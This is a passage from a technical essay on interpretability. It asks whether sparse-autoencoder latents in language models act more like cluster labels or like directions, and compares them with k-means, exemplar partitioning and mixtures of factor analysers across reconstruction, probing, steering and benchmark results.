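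After the main direction was removed from GPT-2's activations, an autoencoder with 64 active latents explained 86% of the remaining variance. Principal component analysis, another simple method, explained 64% using the best 64 components for each activation. The same test would be easy to run for k-means and far more informative than the scores on raw activations.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the right latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each the sum of an average of 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most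 common, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. A batch version of TopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

So an autoencoder can reconstruct a true sum of features fairly well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong. Similarly, k-means could score well even if the activations really are sums of features.

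### The length of the code

K-means describes an activation much more briefly than an autoencoder does. A label for one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits. Choosing 32 of 16,384 latents takes

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

Recording each active latent's activation to 7 bits adds 224 bits, for a total of about 554. In Engels's GPT-2 comparison, a label for one of 3,072 centroids takes less than 12 bits. With the same dictionary size, the autoencoder's code would take about 477 bits. The centroid label therefore explains 87% of the variance, and the autoencoder would use roughly 465 more bits to explain another 8 percentage points.

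Any method needs many bits to reduce a small error in many dimensions, which is why the improvement looks small for the number of bits used. If the remaining 13% were spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions as Gaussian noise, even an ideal code would need about 530 bits to reduce it to 5%. Clusters can't achieve this improvement in practice, because a one-hot code of 330 bits would require about $10^{99}$ centroids. An autoencoder can use such long codes because it forms them by combining a few thousand vectors.

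Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing autoencoders by the length of the code instead of by L0. Their upper bound for an activation is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits for each activity. It exceeds the count above because it also pays for listing the latents in a particular order. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and $B = 7$, the bound is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376.

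They also consider an extreme one-hot code with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and put its length at 13,993 bits. They get this figure by multiplying two terms that the formula adds. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the autoencoder's code, but by much less. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction is only approximate.

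Code length gives a way to judge whether a split is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or it can have three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". As in the colour-word example, adding a latent for the combination lowers L0, but Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that it doesn't always shorten the code. Counting the bits needed to record whether each latent fires gives:

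| How often both are present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

By this standard, the split is worthwhile only if the features occur together often enough.

The result depends on coding each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this so that a person can understand each latent without knowing the others' activations. An ideal code that accounted for which latents occur together would have the same length for both dictionaries, and a single cluster label for the four possible cases would also have that length. Clusters therefore have no disadvantage in bits per activation here, but they need a larger dictionary, which this measure doesn't count.

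Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with different sizes and L0 but the same reconstruction error. In the largest and sparsest autoencoders, the latents looked like whole digits, close to individual training images. The shortest code came from an intermediate autoencoder, whose latents were strokes that several digits share. With a higher L0, the latents became small fragments. Very sparse autoencoders thus worked like a lookup of similar examples, as k-means does.

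### A k-means tree for Qwen

Clusters can also be easy to interpret. In 2026 a researcher built a cluster tree from the layer 20 activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher took a million activations from 50,000 documents, leaving out the first token of each document, then subtracted their mean and scaled them to the same length. K-means divided them into 64 clusters, and five rounds of splitting every cluster in two produced 2,048. The scaling matters because one direction holds 99.7% of the variance in a middle layer of the base model even when the first token is left out, as Delisle and Tan found.

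The 64 clusters already had recognisable themes, including adjectives, verbs, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns divided sensibly, first into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts, and groups of people or things. A cluster of verbs did not divide sensibly, since "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides of its first split. As with Elman's tree, the evidence comes from the meaning of the groups, and here it was mixed.

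Several of the finest clusters contained the word "in". One had it after a verb, another in medical writing, and a third at the start of a sentence. All three came from the same top-level cluster. This closely resembles how latents for "the" divided by subject in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, although k-means has no sparsity penalty and doesn't represent activations as sums of vectors. The pattern of one word splitting into ever narrower contexts therefore isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

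A language model then judged how coherent the clusters were. In each trial it was given 20 snippets of text from one cluster and 20 that each came from a different cluster, and had to pick the single-cluster set. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did nearly as well on the 64 broad clusters as on the 2,048 narrow ones. It was right about 79% of the time for latents from a 65,536-latent autoencoder on the same layer. If the model guessed whenever it found no pattern, it found one in about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the latents.

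Much of this gap may come from the test always choosing the 20 strongest examples as snippets. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. Each latent had only about 39, so the judge saw roughly half of them, including weak activations that are often hard to interpret. Even when there were 2,048 clusters, each had about 5,000 candidates. A fair comparison would run the autoencoder on much more text and take the same top fraction of examples from both methods. The snippets also marked the word that produced the activation, so a cluster that contained a single common word would pass easily.

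The researcher also replaced the activation of the last token in a prompt with one pointing towards a centroid. After "import java", a centroid for "org" in Java code made the model continue with packages whose names begin with "org". This shows that the centroid contains enough information to stand in for a token. But replacing the whole direction changes everything the activation represents, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the cluster as a unit.

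### Exemplar partitioning

K-means needs repeated passes over the data, which is inconvenient with billions of activations. Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning, which came up earlier for the colour-pair experiment, reads the activations only once. It represents each region by an exemplar, a real activation that stays fixed, instead of by a moving centroid:

1. Take a sample of activations, estimate their common centre, subtract it and scale each result to length 1.
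2. Measure the distances between pairs in the sample, using the angle between them. Choose a percentile $p$ of these distances as the threshold.
3. Read the remaining activations in batches, and centre and scale them in the same way. If an activation is within the threshold of the nearest exemplar, add it to that exemplar's region. Otherwise make it a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no exemplars.
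5. Assign any later activation to its nearest exemplar.

Rumbelow chose fixed exemplars because running averages often drifted towards the overall mean and produced regions that contained most of the data. The method also stores the mean of each region's members.

The user sets the threshold, and the number of regions depends on that threshold and the data. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a threshold at the 10th percentile gave 203 regions, and one at the 1st percentile gave 20,295. The number also varies with the kind of text. At one fixed percentile in layer 20, chat produced 89 regions, mathematics 54 and computer code 42. Neither k-means nor an ordinary autoencoder provides this measurement, although it depends on the stopping rule as well as the data.

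The order in which activations are processed affects the result. With the numbers 1, 3 and 4.5 and a threshold of 2, starting from 1 produces two exemplars, 1 and 4.5, while starting from 3 produces only one. Rumbelow built dictionaries from five different orders and matched their regions. A region's stability correlated at about 0.68 with a score that combines its number of members and how closely their directions agree. In the top fifth by this score, the means of matched regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80–0.83, compared with 0.59–0.62 in the bottom fifth. Plain clusters therefore vary with processing order much as autoencoders vary with random seed, but a researcher can estimate the clusters' instability from a single dictionary.

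### Detecting concepts

Rumbelow compared the regions with latents on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as debugging tools or biographical information. For each concept, the benchmark provides short texts with and without it. A method scores every text, and its result is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the region that separated them best, then tested it on 72 others. A region's score for a text was the highest cosine similarity between the region's mean and any token's activation. The best cluster dictionary averaged 0.937. Latents chosen the same way from a Gemma Scope autoencoder averaged 0.911, although the autoencoder had 16,384 latents and the cluster dictionary had only 5,796 regions. Building the regions took about 3.6 million tokens, compared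 with 4 billion for training the autoencoder.

The size of the dictionary made surprisingly little difference when regions were represented by their means:

| Regions | Score with region means | Score with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The smallest dictionary has fewer regions than there are concepts, so some concepts must share a region, yet it scores 0.889. AxBench tests each concept only against its own negative texts, so a dictionary can score well without distinguishing all the concepts from one another. A high score is therefore weak evidence that each concept has its own unit.

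A classifier that used only word counts from each text, and no activations, also reached a high score of 0.931. Classifiers trained on labelled activations reached 0.946, so most of the competing methods fall within a narrow range. The score depends more on how a researcher picks the latent than on whether they use latents or regions. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, but the latent with the matching description scored only 0.755, compared with 0.911 for the best latent found with labels. The benchmark therefore partly measures the quality of the descriptions.

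Most importantly for the clustering view, the test scores each activation by how far it points along a region's mean, not by whether it belongs to that region, so an activation can score highly for many regions at once. The exemplars, which define the actual regions, did worse than the means at every size and beat the autoencoder only in the largest dictionary. The result shows that averaging nearby activations can find useful directions with little compute, but it doesn't show that a one-hot code would detect the concepts.

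Regions work especially well when one concept dominates the activation. Rumbelow studied 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. She built a dictionary for each version and selected the regions that the original model's activations never entered. In 17 versions, the secret word's vector was among the four in the vocabulary closest in direction to the mean of at least one of these regions. Two more versions had regions for related words. Finding the right region is harder for someone who doesn't know the answer. A rule that selected only the two regions where the trained model's activations most outnumbered the original's identified the word in 13 versions.

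### Probing with cluster labels

To test the one-hot code, Rumbelow described each text by the share of its tokens in each region and trained linear probes on these shares to predict properties such as the writer's profession, the sentiment or the programming language. With 203 regions, the probes were 82% as accurate as probes trained on the full activations. This figure rose to 85% with 1,193 regions, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295.

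These percentages overstate performance, because guessing already gets about half the answers right on balanced yes-or-no tasks. The full activations gave an accuracy of 0.959, and the 203 regions gave 0.786. Measured from a chance level of 0.5, the 203 regions kept about 62% of the full activations' advantage, and the largest dictionary kept about 80%. Increasing the number of regions a hundredfold recovered less than half of the missing advantage. One would expect such slow progress if activations combine independent properties, as in the colour-word example.

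When the classifier could use only one number for each text, the regions did about as well as the raw activations, scoring 0.641 and 0.652 respectively. With five numbers, the raw activations did better, scoring 0.780 to the regions' 0.708. The one-number comparison is a weak test because it compares a region with a single coordinate of the activation, and coordinates rarely have a clear meaning. Rumbelow didn't run the same probe on autoencoder latents.

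A strong result for latents on such tests would also need careful handling. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn only in part. In some, the encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights. In others, each decoder vector could move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. They tested them on language-model activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the restricted versions came close to the ordinary ones on four common measures:

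| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute at a time | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A "partly random" dictionary can still have learned a lot. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely new direction, and with 73,728 latents, some starting points will already be fairly good. So the result shows that these benchmarks hardly distinguish a freely trained dictionary from one whose training was restricted, not that random directions are as good as trained ones. If cluster dictionaries matched autoencoders on these benchmarks, that would be equally weak evidence that latents are clusters.

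### Where single regions fall short

The two methods differ more clearly in reconstruction and editing. With 203 regions, exemplar partitioning explained only 53% of the variance, even though the test let the chosen direction vary in length, as a latent's contribution does. Replacing the original activations with these reconstructions made the model's predictions much worse, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no damage. Rumbelow reports these scores only for the smallest layer-12 dictionary, so they partly reflect its size. Unlike k-means, exemplar partitioning also doesn't try to minimise reconstruction error.

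The editing test measures whether changing one unit can alter a single attribute of something in the text without altering its other attributes. The regions scored 0.28 overall and only 0.06 for changing the intended attribute. Korznikov and colleagues report a score of 0.72 for their autoencoders on a test from the same framework, but those had hundreds of times as many latents as there were regions. The regions' low score is unsurprising because no region represents only one attribute, and the colour-pair experiment suggests that a finer partition wouldn't change that.

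Rumbelow also checked whether regions and latents pick out the same tokens. For each region, she took up to 100 tokens whose activations pointed most strongly along its mean, and compared them with the tokens on which each Gemma Scope latent was most active. She counted a match if the F1 score for the two sets was above 0.5. Only 11–20% of regions matched a latent, depending on dictionary size, and at most 6.7% of latents matched a region.

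Some of this mismatch would arise even if both methods had the same target, because two autoencoders that differ only in their random seeds can share fewer than half of their latents. That variation is a weaker explanation for the pattern across partition sizes. The share of regions with a match was highest, at 20%, for the coarsest partition, which has 203 regions, and lowest, at 11%, for the one with 20,295. If the Gemma Scope dictionary's roughly 16,000 latents were small clusters, a partition of similar size should match them best.

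## Do latents act like cluster labels or like directions?

Plain clusters detect concepts best when their means serve as directions, and a one-hot code made from the same clusters loses a good part of the information. A single latent raises the same issue. Its encoder and threshold mark out a firing set, which resembles a cluster, but its decoder vector is a direction that the latent adds in varying amounts. The two descriptions lead to different predictions:

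| | If latents are cluster labels | If latents are directions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity level | Only on or off matters much | The amount matters |
| Related latents | They exclude one another | They combine freely |
| Effect on the network | Depends on where the activation lies | Adding the decoder vector has a similar effect everywhere |

A latent can act like a cluster label in some respects and like a direction in others. In a top-1 autoencoder, for example, only one latent is active for each input, as with cluster labels, but its activation varies in strength, as it would along a direction.

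### Latents without levels

If a latent's activity hardly varies, a fixed amount can replace it at little cost. Let the activity have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ on the inputs where the latent fires. The best fixed amount is $m$, and it recovers a share $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$ of the latent's squared contribution. For three latents with a mean activity of 5:

| Activity when the latent fires | Share recovered by a fixed amount |
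|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 4.5 and 5.5 | 99.7% |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 10 | 75% |
| Usually weak, occasionally very strong (exponential) | 50% |

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries with this restriction built in. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values, as in TopK, and then replaces every positive one with 1:

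$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A jump from 0 to 1 gives training no usable slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. With $k = 32$, the result is still a sum of 32 vectors, which is nothing like a one-hot code. The experiment therefore tests the first row of the table of predictions but provides little evidence about the second.

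Most of the experiments use transcoders, which have the same encoder-decoder structure as sparse autoencoders but predict a network block's output from its input. Quirke and colleagues trained them on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. These transcoders also have a direct linear path from input to output, so some graded information can bypass the on/off latents.

Even so, removing the levels reduced the variance explained, and the language model predicted text less well when the on/off versions replaced the original block. The levels therefore carry information that the network uses.

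The effect on interpretability is harder to read. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge where the latent fires, either on a highlighted token or somewhere in a passage. In the smaller model, the on/off latents scored at least as well as the graded ones on highlighted tokens at every layer and every $k$. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires, the on/off latents often scored lower. The larger model gave these F1 scores:

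| Test | On/off latents | Graded latents |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted token | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Passage | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Highlighted token, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Passage, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the on/off latents score higher than the graded latents in every comparison, although this was a single training run. The poor weighted scores in the smaller model come from latents that fire extremely often, which tended to have low scores. In one layer, the most frequent on/off latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no graded latent fired on more than 10%.

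Quirke and colleagues suspect that these latents absorb the information that weak activity used to carry. They could do this with a binary code. Suppose the network stores a quantity from 0 to 7 along one direction. One graded latent can represent it, and so can three on/off latents with parallel decoder vectors of lengths 4, 2 and 1. If all eight values are equally common, each on/off latent fires half the time. The latent whose vector has length 2 fires on 2, 3, 6 and 7, which have nothing obvious in common, so a person looking at that latent alone would probably call it meaningless. It is unknown whether the trained transcoders do anything like this.

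On/off latents did better at detecting concepts. Quirke and colleagues trained small classifiers on a few latents at a time and tested four layers. They write that the on/off versions did worse before additional training, but in their reported scores those versions are ahead in three of the four layers and average 69.0, against 67.3. This is plausible if most of the test concepts are either present or absent, because recognising a topic, unlike reconstruction, often doesn't require knowing how strongly a latent is active.

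They don't recommend on/off latents for most purposes, but they suggest dictionaries that mix on/off and graded latents, because only some concepts come in degrees.

### Weak and strong activity

Graded latents tend to mean different things at different levels of activity. Quirke and colleagues describe one that fired inside Python docstrings across the top 70% of its examples, but in many unrelated contexts below that. Bricken and colleagues had looked for this pattern more systematically by dividing the range from zero to each latent's maximum activity into 11 equal intervals. One person, who didn't know whether the unit was a latent or a neuron, scored samples from different intervals. Samples from higher intervals fitted the latent's overall interpretation better.

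Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5.

A direction could produce this pattern if the latent's encoder vector has a small inner product with an unrelated feature, since the latent will then activate weakly when that feature is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the latent lies at a slight angle to the feature it should represent.

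The pattern also fits a cluster label, as long as the label is soft. Script is not a matter of degree, since a token can't be four times as Arabic as another. But evidence for membership does come in degrees. Take two round clusters of activations, A and B, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The log-odds that an activation $x$ belongs to A are

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B)\cdot x}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

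This has the same form as an encoder's raw value, $w \cdot x + b$. A latent that measures how likely an activation is to belong to a cluster would therefore vary in strength, and weak activity would mean that membership is uncertain. The rise from 25% to 98% is consistent with such a latent, so graded activity alone is weak evidence against the view that latents act like cluster labels.

How the network uses a latent's activation level is better evidence of whether the latent acts like a label or a direction. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer network, the Arabic latent affects the predictions more when it is more active. But little else could happen in a single layer, because the block they studied feeds almost directly into the output. In deeper networks, later layers could respond to whether a feature is present and ignore how strong it is.

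*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Lindsey's finding that setting a latent to zero hurt a model's performance much more than doubling its activity did. These two changes move the activation equally far in opposite directions, so the asymmetry is what we would expect if the latent acted like a switch that was already on. However, the paper also reports that weakening a latent affected the output almost as strongly as removing it, which we would not expect from a simple switch.

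The asymmetry also has a more ordinary explanation. Suppose the correct next token has log-odds of 2, all contributed by one latent, which gives it a probability of 88%. Removing the latent lowers the probability to 50% and raises the prediction loss by 0.57. Doubling the latent's activity raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss by only 0.11. The latent's effect on the log-odds is linear, but removing it changes the loss about five times as much as doubling it. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of performance would distinguish the two explanations.

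### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Some latents exclude others. Bricken and colleagues found that by the end of a long DNA sequence, their DNA latent is the only one active, so the code for those tokens is one-hot except that the active entry's value can vary. Their main Arabic latent also does not fire on the prefix "al-" in several places where another Arabic latent does. Absorption produces the same kind of exclusion between a parent latent and its child.

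At the other extreme, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Labels from a single partition can't overlap, so their firing rates can add up to at most 100%. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that each affect next tokens starting with a particular letter. The firing rates of these 21 add up to more than 210%, so on average more than two of them are active at once. They make up about a fifth of the layer's dense latents, so by the same reasoning an average token activates more than ten dense latents.

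Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. Sun and colleagues measure this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. For an exact opposite, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A near copy would also score highly, but they found no such duplicates.

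Because activities can't be negative, one latent in such a pair represents positive amounts along a single line and the other represents negative amounts. If the amount is 3, the first latent has activity 3 and the second has activity 0; if the amount is −3, the activities are reversed. The two latents are never active together, just as a point never belongs to two separate clusters, but only because the autoencoder needs two latents to represent one signed quantity. Mutual exclusion is therefore weaker evidence for clusters than the table suggests.

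Dense latents reflect signals in the activations and are not a by-product of training. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what was left. It had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

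The meanings that Sun and colleagues could identify are mostly quantities or broad properties that apply to almost any text:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Sun and colleagues counted a latent if its direction had a rank correlation above 0.4 with one of these distances, in either sign.
- One pair of latents has a combined activity that closely follows the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its next-token predictions are. Removing the pair made the predictions less spread out.
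- Some latents in early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".

The position and entropy latents fit the direction view well. Every token has a position, and only its value varies. A cluster label for position would have to divide the distance into intervals, and do so again within every topic.

The letter latents also show a form of splitting. A broad latent for next tokens starting with C fires on 14% of tokens, and a narrower one for "cu" fires on 0.6%. So splitting occurs among latents that push the output in a certain direction as well as among those that describe the input.

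Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents and expect some of the rest to be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Certain pairs of latents in the middle layers fit neither the cluster-label view nor the direction view, because they follow whatever the current text is about. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

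Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by pushing activations towards one latent of a pair while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The same decoder vector therefore has different effects in different contexts, which contradicts the third prediction of the direction view, at least for these pairs. The result doesn't support the label view either, because a label whose meaning changes with the text doesn't name a fixed region.

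### Does location decide what the network does?

Bricken and colleagues showed that a decoder vector can work outside its usual context. They prompted their network with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held one latent at its highest observed activity. The network then generated text that matched the latent's interpretation. A list of numbers is very different from the inputs that normally activate most of the latents they examined in detail, so the effect must come from the direction itself. This result is less surprising in a one-layer network, where the path from latent to output is nearly linear, than it would be in a deep one.

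Experiments on deeper networks also suggest that location matters. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studies the residual stream, the running activation that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The researchers took activations from different prompts after the first layer, moved in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's, and measured the change in the output. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary between regions. Models with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries grew sharper with more training and were sharper in larger models.

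*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. Moving from one prompt to another typically crosses a single boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's units switch on or off along the way. Gupta and colleagues saw similarly abrupt changes between weekdays. Knowing which of these regions an activation lies in is nearly enough to predict the output, as the label view requires.

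The regions may still be built from directions. Suppose a network reads the ten yes-or-no properties of the earlier example along ten directions, and each reading changes sharply halfway between "no" and "yes". The space then contains 1,024 stable regions, all explained by ten directions. On a straight path between two prompts, all the properties that differ reach their halfway points together, so the path crosses what looks like one boundary. A better test would change one property at a time and check whether the output changes in the same way from every starting region. These experiments also don't compare the regions with the firing sets of latents, which may be much smaller.

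### A centre plus a local offset

A description of activations can also use both ideas. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained mixtures of factor analysers on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The method models an activation in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions of local variation, and $z$ contains the amounts. Describing an activation takes two steps. The method first uses the centres, local directions and noise levels to calculate how probable each region is. It then estimates $z$ for the likely regions, shrinking the offset slightly because part of it is probably noise.

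The earlier region has its mean at (10, 4) and a variance of 9 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. If noise accounts for 0.25 of the variance in each direction, only the horizontal direction has any variance left to model. The point (13, 5) then becomes about (12.92, 4), compared with (13, 4) without shrinking.

Shafran and colleagues used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions. They started from k-means centroids and trained on 100 million activations. In one region for the word "National", moving towards the centre made words such as "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. Moving along one local direction made "League" and "Football" more likely, and another did the same for "Committee" and "Congress". The centre acts like a label for the word, and the directions describe how it is used. In Gemma, the share of regions that captured narrow patterns grew with the number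 of regions, which again resembles splitting. Llama's regions stayed mostly broad even with 32,000.

The offsets matter for accuracy. Replacing each activation with its k-means centroid gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of a mixture with equally many regions. Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders had lower errors in all settings, but their own figures are more even:

| Layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 clusters |
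|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The largest mixture is better in two of the four layers. It stores 352,000 centres and directions, compared with about 65,000 latents in the autoencoder for Gemma.

### Which description is easier to interpret?

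Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts, judged whether each part was interpretable, and calculated what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable ones. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the autoencoders.

However, the two methods faced different tests. A mixture splits each activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset. The centre needed a recognisable theme. For the offset, people compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours inside the region and with the ten farthest points. They accepted the offset if the activation shared a concept with the neighbours that was absent or much weaker in the farthest points, and they didn't have to interpret any single direction. An autoencoder splits an activation into many parts, and each latent's description, written in advance by a language model, had to match the text.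 Another language model judged the matches, and its judgments agreed substantially but imperfectly with people's.

Those descriptions are a weak point in the comparison. On the concept-detection benchmark discussed earlier, the latent whose description matched the concept scored much lower than the best latent found with labelled examples. Some of the 71% that failed may therefore be good latents with bad descriptions. A fairer comparison would apply the neighbour test to an autoencoder's whole reconstruction, or require a written description for every local direction in the mixture. The current result shows that people can easily use a description of the form "which region, and which neighbours within it", but it doesn't show that latents are meaningless.

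### Steering towards a place or along a direction

The steering experiments bear more directly on the third prediction. Shafran and colleagues changed activations in two ways:

$$x \to (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \to x + \alpha d_i.$$

The left formula moves the activation part of the way to a cluster centre, and the right one adds a decoder vector. The left formula equals $x + \alpha(\mu_k - x)$, so it also adds a vector, but one that depends on the starting activation $x$.

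The model continued the phrase "I think that", and a language model scored the continuations for the intended concept and for fluency. In Gemma, moving activations towards a cluster centre gave a median combined score roughly twice that of autoencoder latents. In Llama the median was about a third higher overall, though the reverse was true in one of the two layers. The gain came from higher concept scores, and fluency was usually somewhat lower. Telling the model which concept to discuss worked better than either method.

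They also swapped the two formulas in one layer of Gemma, using 100 centres and 100 latents:

| | Moving towards it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| Latents | 0.177 | 0.195 |

Centres lose about half their effect when Shafran and colleagues add them like directions. For latents, the drop is 0.018, which could easily be chance with 100 latents and a spread of about 0.2, although the researchers call it sharp. On this evidence, centres work better as points than as directions, while latents work about equally well as either.

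A centre includes the average of all activations, so adding it also adds a large vector unrelated to the concept. Subtracting that average first would better test whether centres work as directions. Moving halfway to a centre erases half of the original activation, which loses little information when the prompt has as little content as "I think that".

### Two kinds of information in one benchmark

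Shafran and colleagues also used a benchmark that asks whether changing selected parts of an activation changes the model's answer in the intended way. Three tasks concern the continent, language or country that goes with a name. The fourth concerns multiple-choice questions, where the network keeps a pointer to the position of the right option. The scores for Gemma, in per cent, were:

| Method | Continent | Language | Country | Pointer |
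|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Mixture, centres only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| Principal components | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |

Centres alone are enough for the facts about names but fail on the pointer, where they reach 39%, no better than the full mixture in early layers. Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyser for the whole space, which has directions but no regions, and it matched the mixture on all three facts. The same information can therefore be described by regions or by directions, so the benchmark can't establish that the network stores continents as regions and the pointer as a direction.

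The pointer clearly needs directions, but they probably don't have to be specific to a region. Principal components, which are one set of directions for the whole space, came close to the mixture on the pointer in Gemma and beat it in Llama, by 74.3% to 70.5%. Shafran and colleagues take the single factor analyser's score of only 35% as evidence that the pointer needs local directions, since it also uses one set for the whole space. But the single factor analyser had at most 50 directions, which may have been too few.

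The mixture's lead over the autoencoder deserves some caution as well, because Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training prompts.

### Latents as labels by design

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* explicitly treats a very small autoencoder as a clustering method and uses different objects as cluster labels and as directions. The researchers averaged the activations within each of 430,122 sentences of model reasoning and trained dictionaries in which three latents could be active. They then used only the strongest latent to label the type of reasoning step in each sentence. For one dictionary of 15 latents, a person's independently written labels fully or partly matched the automatic labels in 14 cases.

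The researchers next set out to make an ordinary model reason like a version of itself with extra training in reasoning. They trained a separate vector for each category instead of using the decoder vectors, on the grounds that an autoencoder finds directions that explain variance, which need not be the ones that change behaviour. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the strongest latent to select the category and added that category's vector to the ordinary model's activation. A small extra network determined how much of the vector to add.

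Choosing a category and applying its vector closed about 76% of the gap in mathematical accuracy for four models whose extra training rewarded good answers, and about 11% for four that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. In two of the rewarded models, the recovery depended on both the label and the direction. Choosing the category at random cut it from about 77% to 20–28%, and keeping the right category but replacing its vector with a random one made the models worse than before.

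The decoder vectors would have made poor directions anyway, because their cosine similarities to one another were close to 1 across the dictionaries tested. The latents differed much more in when they fired than in what they added. In the same study, retraining with new random seeds reproduced 93.3% of the latents at a similarity of 0.7 or more. The high similarities between decoder vectors weaken this as evidence of stability, since that threshold is easy to pass if most of the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

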